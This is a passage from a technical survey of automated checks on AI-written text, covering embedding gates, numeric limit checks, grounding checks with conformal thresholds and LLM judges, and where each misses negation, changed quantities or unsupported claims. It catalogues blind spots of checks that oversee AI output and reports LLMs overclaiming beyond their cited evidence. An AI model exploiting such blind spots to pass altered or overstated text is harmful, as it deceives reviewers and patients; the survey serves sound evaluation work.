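*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports similar results with different models and texts. Eight of nine models rated the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as more similar to its negation than to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth scored the two equally. Across a benchmark of close paraphrases, eight general-purpose models scored the paraphrase higher than the negation 77% of the time on average. On SemAntoNeg, a harder benchmark that mixes negations with antonyms and offers three candidates, they averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing. Larger size helped in some cases, and a model built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2 reached 82%.

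NevIR is a search benchmark of document pairs that differ in negation, with one query for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that ignores negation scores lower because it tends to rank the same document first both times. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) reports 16.2% and 22.6% for two OpenAI embedding models and 39% for GritLM-7B, the best model that embeds each text separately. A Jina AI reranker, which reads the query and document together, scored 65.2%.

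*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) divided NevIR by type of negation and found that models did better on a plain "not" than on negation inside a word, as in "unsafe", or negation that a word only implies, as in "withhold". A team that tests its gate only by inserting "not" may therefore overestimate how well the gate handles negation. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that negated sentences became harder to tell apart from lightly altered ones as sentences grew longer.

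The low robustness scores in *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025), a benchmark of embedding models, are weaker evidence about altered meaning than they first appear. Five commercial models from OpenAI, Cohere, Voyage and Google scored between 0.011 and 0.319, while a simple count of character edits scored 0.333. The test checks whether a document is most similar to a copy with typographical noise, less similar to its own summary, and least similar to a copy with altered meaning. The main text gives negation and factual changes as examples of altered meaning, but the appendix describes only shuffling the document's sentences or words. Shuffling sentences often leaves the facts of a news article intact, whereas the typographical noise is heavy, with one version deleting every tenth character.

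The scoring is also unclear, since the main text counts a document only if all three orderings hold, while the appendix averages the three. Under averaging, a method that always satisfied one ordering and never the other two would score 0.333. SAGE shows that these models handle noise and scrambled text badly, but it has no separate score for negation, so it shouldn't count as evidence about reversed instructions.

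Newer models have not obviously fixed the problem, although the most recent broad test covers sentiment rather than negation. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) examined eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026, including Microsoft's Harrier and version 5 of Jina AI's embedding models. A simple classifier on the embeddings could tell positive from negative sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity between sentences of the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between sentences of opposite sentiment. This gap showed no upward trend over the five years.

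Naser Moghadasi attributes the small gap to dilution, because cosine similarity adds up all the directions in an embedding and sentiment accounts for little of the total. In the four models with published figures, the direction that separates positive from negative sentences carries between 2.4% and 6.7% of the embeddings' total variance. The models also ranked sentences poorly by sentiment. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which had the most accurate classifier, scored 64.3 out of 100 for ranking sentences of the same sentiment first, where ignoring sentiment would give roughly 50. The small gap alone doesn't prove poor ranking, since even topic produced gaps of only 0.02 to 0.08.

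Research on embeddings that match text with images has similar findings for negation itself. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moves a text's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction, and concludes that the problem is how the similarity score uses the embedding. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that queries for a sound and for its absence produced strongly correlated rankings of sound recordings (0.76 for one model and 0.94 for another).

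### What training and adapters gain

If the embedding already contains the information, developers can try to make the score use it, and some do this by retraining the encoder. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, had GPT-3.5 write four kinds of negation and two kinds of hedge for each of 31,000 sentences. They trained the MPNet encoder to place each original sentence near its hedged versions and far from its negated ones. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, trained encoders to find arguments for or against a claim, using arguments with the wrong stance as negative examples.

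Adapters leave the encoder unchanged and adjust the embeddings it produces. Cao gives each dimension k of the embedding a weight proportional to exp(a·vₖ), where vₖ measures how much that dimension helps score paraphrases above negations, and a sets the strength of the correction. Naser Moghadasi trains a small network that converts existing embeddings into new ones arranged by sentiment.

Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, use a method that requires no training. They found that one image model scored "dog but not giraffe" at 0.26 and "dog and giraffe" at 0.27 against the same picture. Their method scores the parts of a query separately as well as together. It subtracts the score for "dog" alone from the score for "dog" plus "giraffe" to measure what "giraffe" contributed, and uses such differences to correct the ranking.

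| Method | Measure | Before | After | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, retrained MPNet | NevIR, both queries right | 8.1% | 40.6% | general retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 35.8 |
| Sparacino and colleagues, retrained Qwen3-Embedding-8B | results with the wrong stance | 39.7% | 2% | off-topic results rose from 5.6% to 12.9% on another dataset |
| Cao, weighted dimensions | paraphrase preferred to negation | 77.3% | 81.9% | correlation with human similarity ratings fell by 1 point |
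| Naser Moghadasi, added network on Harrier-0.6B | ranking by sentiment | 73.6 | 91.8 | correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 82.5 to 42.4 |
| Vexler and colleagues, no training | NevIR, both queries right | 25.6% | 50.8% | the query must come in separate parts |

These gains are real and some are large, but several come with a loss of the topic matching that makes embeddings useful. A developer can limit the damage by keeping the original embedding for search and using the adapted one only where polarity matters, as Cao recommends. Naser Moghadasi also tried joining the original and adapted embeddings, which reduced the loss in general similarity from about 40 points to between 2 and 12.

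It is less certain whether the gains carry over to new kinds of text. When Cao learned the weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples, average accuracy on the rest of that benchmark rose by 14.5 points, but it rose by only 2.4 points when the weights were learned from simple inserted negations. Frias's repairs similarly failed on text from a different source. Adding an ordinary reranker doesn't solve the problem either. In Sparacino and colleagues' tests, a reranker only lowered the rate of wrong-stance results from 39.7% to 38.5%, and when they applied it after their retrained encoder, the rate rose from 2% to 35.3%.

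Truong and colleagues' training has a drawback for instructions. It uses hedged sentences as good matches for the original, so it pulls "I will probably go to school" towards "I will go to school", and its list of hedging words includes "should". This is reasonable for general text, where a hedge changes the meaning less than a denial does. In a protocol, it may make the gate more likely to accept a change from "must" to "should", which was already one of the two kinds of edit the guard handled worst. Truong and colleagues did not test this case, so a team that wants to use such an encoder in a gate should test it.

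Frias advises treating a cosine threshold as a check on wording. He also advises testing any gate before release on pairs of texts that share wording but differ in the decision, and on pairs that express the same decision in mostly different words. None of the four software test suites in the audit contained a pair with shared wording and opposite decisions. Somebody other than the gate's developers should write the test pairs, since the repair that scored 0.750 on one set of texts would have looked ready for release until someone tested it on the other.

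## Numbers, units and limits

The guard that Frias audited did even worse on changed quantities than on negation. Quantities are hard for a similarity score because a value's closeness to a limit doesn't determine whether it meets the limit. If a stake must be over 15%, a stake of 14.9% fails even though it is much closer to 15% than a stake of 90%, which passes.

*NumColBERT* (Fujimaki and Kato, 2026) represents a numeric condition as a value, a comparison (=, < or >) and a unit, so "over 500 GB" becomes (500, >, GB). Testing a quantity against this condition means converting the units and then comparing the values. A 1 TB drive meets the condition because it holds 1,000 GB, but a 256 GB drive does not. A figure of 600 Mbps can't be compared with 500 GB because it is a transfer speed.

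An embedding model has no separate step for interpreting numbers or limits. Its tokeniser may split "1,100" into "1", "," and "100", and pooling then mixes the vectors for these pieces with those for all the other words. Neither step marks the first "1" as a thousand or treats "over 1,100" as ruling out lower numbers. A model could learn to do both, but contrastive training rarely requires it to.

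### Ranking answers to "over 15%"

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, built a dataset called EmbedNum-1K to measure how well embeddings preserve numbers. They started with 4,966 questions about financial data, each paired with a database query. They kept the 545 whose query had exactly one number, a "greater than" or "less than" sign, and no dates. An LLM wrote a twin of each question with the comparison flipped, and the team selected 1,000 questions, half asking for values above a threshold and half for values below one. The LLM then wrote two answers to each question that differ only in the number. For example:

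- Question: "Who owns over 15% of the company?"
- Correct answer: "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake."
- Wrong answer: "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake."

A model gets a point if the correct answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question, so guessing scores 50%. Deng and colleagues made 18 versions of the dataset with the numbers in different formats. Across all of them, 13 embedding models averaged 54%. These are the results for some of the formats:

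| Format | Example | Average of 13 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers from 1 to 999 | 235 | 51.9% | 53.7% |
| Single-digit integers | 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Four-digit integers | 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Four decimal places | 8.7713 | 50.8% | 54.9% |
| Single digits with a percent sign | 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| Single digits divided by ten | 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% |

On 1,000 questions, a model that guesses scores between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. For integers from 1 to 999, 11 of the 13 models scored in that range. A model fine-tuned on financial text did no better overall than the model it was built from.

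The conference version of the paper, by Deng, Duan and colleagues (2026), gives separate scores for "above" and "below" questions. One model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, got 67% of the "above" questions right but only 35% of the "below" questions. It therefore ranked the larger number first about as often when the question asked for a smaller number (65%) as when it asked for a larger one (67%). Eleven of the 13 models favoured the larger number in this way.

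EmbedNum-1K tests only whether the better of two answers ranks higher, which is easier than judging one answer alone, as a gate must. The dataset is also synthetic and leaves out arithmetic, dates and unit conversion.

The embeddings may still contain the numbers, even though cosine similarity makes little use of them. Deng and colleagues fitted a linear regression to recover the number from each answer's embedding. They reported adjusted R² values above 1, normally the maximum, and interpreted higher values as better fits. But the standard formula for adjusted R² gives values above 1 when an embedding has more dimensions than there are test answers, and a higher value then means a worse fit. If the test had 300 answers, the 1.01 they report for most of the largest models corresponds to an ordinary R² of at least 0.8, which would mean the regression recovered the numbers fairly well.

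### Newer models and number-aware training

Newer embedding models are not clearly better at handling quantities. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models, including the recent Harrier and Qwen3 families, on short expressions of length, mass, volume and time. For instance, a model should rate "2 meters" as more similar to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The models got 68.1% of these comparisons right on average, and the best got 75.4%. Size did not help in the Qwen3 family, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% and the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%.

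The errors suggest that similarity depends heavily on how a number is written. The two models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely both placed 2.5 metres nearer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. The same quantity in two units should have a similarity close to 1, but in these models even the best-matched units, seconds and milliseconds, reached only about 0.9. They also tried learning a weight for each embedding dimension, but this raised accuracy on new pairs only from 66.9% to 68.4%.

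These scores are higher than those on EmbedNum-1K, but the task is easier because the numbers have no surrounding sentence and the model only has to judge how close they are. An embedding model could judge closeness perfectly and still be unable to apply a limit. For example, in one EmbedNum-1K question the correct answer is a price-to-earnings ratio above 200, and the options are 220 and 180, which are equally far from 200.

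Training can improve the ranking. ColBERT, a search model, keeps a separate vector for every token and scores a document D against a query Q by

S(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

which adds up each query token's best match in the document. A limit usually takes up one or two tokens, so strong matches on the other words can outweigh it. Fujimaki and Kato multiplied the vectors of number tokens in the query by a learned weight and trained the model on sentences that met or broke the query's condition. They measured the order of the top ten results on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.50 to 0.59 on financial sentences and from 0.44 to 0.50 on medical ones, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The output is still a ranking, though, and no point on its scale corresponds to the limit.

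### Noticing a changed figure

An LLM judge reads the source and the output together, so it has a much better chance of noticing that 3.5% has become 6%. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, took true claims from fact-checking sites and altered their numbers to make them false. They then gave each claim to several models with evidence about the original figure. This is how often GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, marked the altered claims as false:

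| Change | Example | Marked false |
|---|---|---|
| Range that excludes the true value | "30 million" to "10–15 million" | 93.4% |
| Random number of the same length | "12 points" to "47 points" | 90.1% |
| Wrong value in words | "3.5%" to "thirty-five percent" | 86.1% |
| Flipped sign | "5%" to "-5%" | 39.2% |
| Hidden number | "3.5%" to "####" | 17.0% |

GPT-5.4 Pro also marked 22% of the unaltered true claims as false. Claims with hidden numbers are impossible to check rather than false, but the models could answer only "true" or "false", so the result for these claims looks worse than it is. The result for flipped signs is based on about 50 claims.

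Small changes to a number are harder to catch than large ones. Aarnes and Setty measured this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It judged 88.0% of claims correctly when the new value was within 10% of the original, and 96.7% when the value had changed by more than 100%.

Judges also reject some true claims when a figure appears in a different form. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) replaced exact figures with ranges that contained them, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accepted 80% of true claims with exact figures but only 55% with ranges. The drop was much smaller for GPT-5, from 76% to 73%.

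Warning an LLM judge about altered numbers can help it catch more of them, but can also make it reject more true claims. When the prompt included examples of altered claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on caught 88% of flipped signs, up from 59%, but accepted only 63% of the unaltered true claims, down from 72%.

### Doing the arithmetic

A wrong total can be harder to catch than a changed figure, because the correct total may not appear anywhere and the judge has to calculate it. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) took the financial statements of 43 large US companies and made copies with one figure changed, usually by 0.5% to 20%. In the main comparison, 14 LLM runs each judged 43 clean statements and 62 with a planted error. Nine runs flagged 95–100% of the clean statements. A check that flags almost every statement will catch almost every error, but its flags don't help a reviewer find the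 statements that contain errors.

The prompt may explain some of these false alarms, because it told the models to check subtotals when the statements didn't show every line that goes into them. One run raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements, though with so few statements its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8%. That run caught every planted error when the changed figures had decimals that gave them away, such as $534.66 million in a statement otherwise in whole millions. After Panda rounded the figures, the run caught 79%.

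Panda also wrote a program with 15 accounting rules. It caught 52.8% of 1,942 planted errors and raised no false alarms, but Panda had constructed the clean statements to satisfy those rules. At its strictest setting, the program caught every mismatch between linked figures in different statements, even at 0.5%, but missed errors of any size that no rule covered. A version with 30 rules caught every error but also flagged every clean statement, because some of the new rules treated incomplete lists of items as complete.

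In long documents, a checker also has to find the relevant figures. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, including impossible dates, wrong units and wrong calculations. GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required reasoning, such as miscalculations and conflicting figures, but only 28% of its reports of such errors were right. Human reviewers found fewer (44%), but 85% of their reports were right. A report counted as right only if it identified both the sentence and the type of error. GPT-4o had generated the planted errors, which may have given it an advantage.

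*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separates the arithmetic from the other steps in standard medical calculations, such as estimating kidney function from a description of a patient. GPT-4o scored 62.7% when only the final answer counted and could be off by up to 5%, but 43.6% when the formula, extracted values, arithmetic and answer all had to be right.

Wang and colleagues then gave the models the formulas and had them write code to do the calculations. On questions that use an equation, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 43% to 78% and GPT-4o's from 44% to 64%. Running code removes arithmetic errors, but it can't correct a value that the model misread. One error they list is reading 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL. For creatinine, a blood measure used to assess kidney function, that makes the value about 88 times too high.

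### Applying the limit

A judge that reliably detects changed figures may still apply a limit wrongly. Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on altered claims, and it then detected 97.7% of them, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro. They also tested it on pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit to a number, where one sentence supported a claim and the other refuted it. The fine-tuned model judged both sentences correctly in only 54% of pairs, compared with 84% for the original model.

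The errors followed a consistent pattern because the fine-tuned model had learned to check whether two figures were roughly equal. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. This check was enough for the first test because the altered values usually differed clearly from the evidence. Describing the mistake in the prompt recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Training on both kinds of example raised accuracy above 98% on both tests, so a model can learn to apply limits, but a high score on altered figures doesn't show that it has learned to do so.

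### A daily dose, step by step

Suppose a protocol sets a limit of "maximum 4 g in 24 hours" for a drug, and an AI system's rewrite tells staff to give "1,000 mg every 4 hours". Both texts contain the numeral 4, but it means grams in one and hours in the other. The check has four steps:

1. Extract the values. The limit is at most 4 g in 24 hours, and the instruction is 1,000 mg every 4 hours.
2. Convert the units. 1,000 mg is 1 g.
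3. Multiply. There are 24 / 4 = 6 doses in 24 hours, so the total is 6 × 1 g = 6 g.
4. Compare. 6 g is more than 4 g, so the instruction exceeds the limit by 2 g.

A program can do the last three steps exactly and will give the same answer every time. The first step requires language understanding, because small differences in wording change what the program has to calculate:

| Instruction | Total in 24 hours | Within the limit? |
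|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg every 4 hours | 6 g | no |
| 1,000 mg every 6 hours | 4 g | yes |
| 500 to 1,000 mg every 4 hours | 3 to 6 g | not always |
| 1,000 mg every 4 hours if needed, up to 4 doses in 24 hours | up to 4 g | yes |

The first and last instructions have the same dose and interval, so a program that received only those two values would wrongly block the last one. The wording of the limit also matters, because exactly 4 g meets "maximum 4 g" but not "less than 4 g". A 5% tolerance, like the one in the medical calculation test, would let 4.2 g through.

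Someone or something also has to establish that both texts are about the same drug, that the limit applies to this patient, and that no other medicine on the list contains the same ingredient. An LLM can help establish these facts and extract the values, but the program calculates with whatever values it receives. If the LLM extracts "1,000 µg" instead of "1,000 mg", the program will correctly calculate a total of 6 mg and pass the instruction.

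Two rules reduce this risk. The program should stop if a value, unit or interval is missing, and it should require every extracted quantity to appear word for word in the instruction. The second rule catches this mistake because "1,000 µg" doesn't appear in it, but the rule doesn't catch a correctly copied dose that belongs to a different drug.

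## Finding unsupported statements with similarity and entailment scores

A grounding check is software that compares an AI system's answer with the documents that should support it, to find statements they don't support. Every word and number in such a statement can still appear in the documents, as when the system copies a dose correctly but attaches it to the wrong drug.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

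A typical grounding check first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. For every claim, it finds the source passage that fits best and scores the claim against that passage, using either cosine similarity or an entailment classifier. The whole answer then gets the score of its worst claim:

support(answer) = min over claims c of [ max over passages d of s(c, d) ]

When a classifier does the scoring, s(c, d) is the probability it assigns to "d entails c". In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) uses this formula and treats each sentence of the answer as a claim.

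Suppose a patient's record contains two passages, "The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin daily" and "The patient takes 40 mg of simvastatin at night". An AI summary reads "The patient takes warfarin, and 5 mg of simvastatin at night." A good classifier might give these probabilities:

| Claim | Warfarin passage | Simvastatin passage | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes warfarin. | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
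| The patient takes 5 mg of simvastatin at night. | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The summary scores 0.04, so the check flags it. Averaging would hide the error in a longer summary, since nine claims at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89. But using the lowest score causes more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of correct claims and its errors are independent, it will flag 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) of fully correct answers that contain 20 claims.

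Cosine similarity would probably pass the simvastatin claim, which differs from its passage only in the number. The same cosine calculation finds the passage and scores the claim, so no later step tests whether the passage supports the claim. A search can easily return a passage that refutes it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, for the scientific claims it examined, refuting passages shared nearly as many words with the claims as supporting passages did.

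### Bad splits, scattered evidence and missing knowledge

Splitting text into separate statements can change what it means. "The participant may resume the drug if the ECG is normal" might become "The participant may resume the drug" and "The ECG is normal". The protocol supports neither statement, so the check raises a false alarm. Splitting can also cause the check to miss an unsupported statement. When "It was stopped in March" stands alone, a passage about any drug that the patient stopped in March appears to support it.

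Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report both gains and losses from checking claims in parts in *GauntletScore*. They sell the checker, which asks two or three AI models about each part of a claim and combines their answers. On multi-sentence summaries of news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of those models caught 21 when it checked each summary whole. On claims from Wikipedia, the checker accepted 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the same model alone. Many of the claims it wrongly rejected were fair paraphrases or lacked only a trivial detail.

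The formula also scores one passage at a time, so it can't combine evidence. If a February note gives a dose of 5 mg and a March note gives 10 mg, together they support "The dose doubled in March", but neither does alone. A classifier given the whole record avoids this problem if the record fits within its input limit. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the beginning of a cited passage makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is.

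Checking some correct claims requires knowledge that the source doesn't state. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that an LLM judge checking claims against Wikipedia often withheld a verdict unless a passage stated the fact explicitly, while human annotators had accepted an inference. For example, the judge treated "started living" as ambiguous in claims that used the phrase to mean birth. Letting a checker use more outside knowledge would reduce such false alarms, but the checker might then accept a claim because it is generally true, even though the patient's record doesn't contain it.

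### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Whatever produces the score, the check needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from known faults, so that the check catches a chosen share of new ones. Goo and colleagues' version works on support scores, where a low score means weak support:

1. Collect n claims that people have labelled as unsupported, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
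3. For a target catch rate of 1 − α, compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the kth score as the threshold, and flag every new claim that scores at or below it.

With 99 labelled faults and a target of 95%, k is 95. If a new fault comes from the same population as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. Its score is no higher than the threshold in 95 of those places, so the check has at least a 95% chance of catching it. The "+ 1" matters when labelled faults are scarce. With 25 labelled faults and a target of 90%, Goo and colleagues' threshold caught 92% of new faults, while a plain percentile caught 85%. A 95% target needs at least 19 labelled faults, because k is larger than n when there are fewer.

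The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold may catch fewer faults than the target. It also doesn't limit false alarms. Even a score that is the same for every claim meets any target, because the check flags every claim.

The guarantee fails if new faults are harder to spot than the ones used for calibration. Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of easy faults, which they made by pairing claims with unrelated passages from the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of claims where the passage was on topic but people had judged that it didn't support the claim. Calibrating on faults like these restored the guarantee but gave reviewers more citations to read.

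In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness. Their filter deletes low-scoring claims so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is true. When they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, the share of fully true answers fell below the target. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data brought the share back up to the target, but the filter then deleted every claim in many more answers.

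### Sinha's test of embeddings

Sinha used conformal calibration to compare checks at the same catch rate. The main check averaged the claim-by-claim entailment score with two others: the cosine similarity between the whole response and its closest document, and the share of the response's words with no close match in the documents. Sinha set the target at 95% of faults and counted false alarms on four test sets:

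| Test set | Source of the faulty answers | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to catch because they don't fit the document. On a scale where higher means more suspicious, they averaged 0.49 and correct answers averaged 0.11, and the two sets of scores didn't overlap. On HaluEval, faulty answers averaged 0.33 and correct ones 0.30, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty answers also flagged every correct one.

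Sinha concludes that all methods based on "semantic similarity", including entailment classifiers, fail on realistic errors, and that only an LLM judge's reasoning succeeds. The HaluEval results support this for embeddings but not for entailment classifiers. Balanced accuracy here follows from the other two columns:

| Method | Faults caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% | 47% |
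| BGE reranker, which reads both texts together | 94.9% | 99% | 48% |
| Two entailment classifiers combined | 93.2% | 57% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% | 80% |

The pair of entailment classifiers raised far too many false alarms for most uses, but it performed well above chance, while the embedding model performed slightly below chance. Sinha treats both methods as the same kind of failure despite this large difference. However, the single entailment classifier in Sinha's main check flagged every correct answer, so the result depends heavily on which classifiers a team uses.

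Comparing the embeddings' 100% false alarm rate with the judge's 7% is also unfair, because the judge caught far fewer faults and missed a third of them. Sinha estimates that an embedding-based check that also caught 67% would still have a false alarm rate of about 78%, so the judge does have an advantage over embeddings. Sinha gives no such estimate for the entailment classifiers. Their false alarm rate at 67% caught would be at most 57% and possibly much lower, so the size of the judge's lead over them is unknown.

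The other test sets provide weaker evidence. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts were faulty, so the 50% false alarm rate was measured on only about 19 correct texts and is very uncertain. The cosine score compared whole responses with documents, so a single wrong detail in a long summary would barely change it. Checking each claim separately might work better. All the answers came from older models. Sinha predicts that embeddings will work less well as models write more plausible errors, but the main evidence for this compares GPT-3's biographies with ChatGPT's answers, which differ in task as well as in model.

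### Entailment classifiers on newer tests

Entailment classifiers look better in experiments where Chen and colleagues checked AI-written biographies against Wikipedia pages. A small classifier trained on whole documents matched or beat open LLMs prompted to rate each claim, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation of one of them, gpt-oss-20b. Such classifiers may not transfer to other text, as Frias's failed repair showed.

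Goo and colleagues compared three checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages with human labels:

| Checker | AUROC | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model for checking citations | 0.88 | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.87 | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa entailment classifier | 0.90 | 25% | 97% |

The AUROCs are too close to tell the checkers apart with so few pairs. The checkers differ in the other columns because each has its own default threshold. The classifier's default rejects three quarters of the supported claims, so a team that judged it by that result would discard a checker that ranks claims as well as GPT-4o does.

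Default thresholds also affect published error rates. Five checkers run on the same text from AI research assistants gave rates of unsupported citations from about 3% to about 18%. When one of the three checkers in the table flagged a citation, another accepted it 60–80% of the time. An "unsupported citation rate" therefore means little without the name of the checker and the threshold used.

### What specialised checkers still miss

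The main public benchmark for grounding checks is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 human-labelled test claims from 11 datasets. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the five best published systems in November 2026 had average balanced accuracies between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. GauntletScore reached 79.5%, matching the best of them.

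These checkers do far better than Sinha's on some of the same material. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore caught 91% of unsupported claims with 15% false alarms, whereas Sinha's check caught 94.5% with 88% false alarms. Sinha scored whole responses rather than individual claims, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Performance varies widely between datasets, however. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, the leading systems all score about 60%, not far above chance.

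The averages also don't show how many unsupported claims go undetected. One of GauntletScore's component models, used alone, accepted 89% of supported claims but missed 33% of unsupported ones. The full system missed 23% but rejected more supported claims. On news summaries it missed 42%, even though it had the best score on the leaderboard for them. Those summaries are mostly correct with one wrong detail, such as a time or quantity, much like a faulty summary of a patient's record.

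Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared one of the top five, Jev, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark. Their balanced accuracies were nearly equal, at 73.3% and 73.8%, but Jev missed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23%) and GPT-6 Astra missed 28 (14%). A higher reasoning setting lowered GPT-6 Astra's miss rate only to 13%. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and GPT-6 Astra $8.93. The more expensive model is clearly better for a team mainly concerned with missed claims, but it still misses about one unsupported claim in seven, which is too many for it to approve text on its own.

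### Claims that go further than their citations

A citation can be real and relevant and still not support the sentence it follows. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook that covers the topic but defines the series as an infinite sum.

Unsupported statements are often stronger than their source. For example, a study finds that a drug "was associated with" fewer strokes, and the AI system writes that it "prevents" them. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) tests whether LLM judges notice such overclaiming. Its benchmark, ForceBench, has 198 pairs of claims, with each pair about a single cited passage. One claim matches the passage, and the other goes slightly too far in its certainty, scope, dates, numbers or the relation it asserts. A judge should score the matching claim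 higher.

Four LLM judges failed on 47.2% of pairs when an ordinary prompt asked how well the passage supported the claim. Simple measures of word and name overlap failed on only 33–36%. When the prompt instead asked whether the passage justified the claim's strength, the judges failed on 24.5%. Listing the types of overclaiming didn't lower this rate further. The judges detected changes from association to causation most easily and had more trouble with changes to numbers, dates and degrees of certainty. Because the pairs are deliberately difficult, these rates don't show how often judges miss overclaiming in ordinary text.

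A matching topic can mislead LLM judges in legal work too. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations and replaced either the cited case or only the page number, then gave LLMs the text of the new case or page. The LLMs caught 93–100% of the citations changed to an unrelated case, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs. They often missed a wrong page because it was on the right topic. When told to verify that the cited page itself gave support, they caught more wrong pages but also raised more false alarms. Some of the missed pages may not be errors, since legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84–88% of the time in a small sample.

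LLMs often claim more than their quoted evidence supports, even when every quotation is accurate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 LLMs to answer clinical questions from four medical guidelines and to support each claim with an exact quotation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave accurate quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

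Most of Claude Opus 5's shortfall came from incomplete quotation. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for further quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A team using such a check can search the rest of the source before treating a claim as unsupported. Exact matching can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but it can't show that the quotation covers the dose, condition or degree of certainty in the claim.

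## How an LLM judge scores a small change in meaning

An LLM judge given both texts can compare "Withhold" with "Administer" directly and treat the difference as decisive. Whether its score reflects that difference depends on the prompt's instructions and scoring scale, and on how much unchanged text surrounds the altered word.

### Inside a judge call

The model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written, so the order of the reply matters. An example prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) asks for an explanation and then a score from 1 to 5, so the explanation can influence the score. The basic prompt in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) asks for the verdict first, so the explanation can only justify a choice the model has already written. This distinction is less clear for models that reason before replying. The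 software that sent the prompt then extracts the verdict or score and ignores the rest of the reply, unless someone has arranged to store it.

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so repeating the same call can give different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from 12 judge models. At least one rating in five differed from that judge's most frequent score.

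Judge calls come in three main forms:

- **Scoring one output.** The judge returns a label or a number. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* offers both, as a pass or fail based on a category and as a score from 0 to 1.
- **Comparing two outputs.** The judge picks the better one. This suits a contest between chatbots, but a winner can still be unacceptable. If two rewrites both say "Administer the study drug", the better-written one wins.
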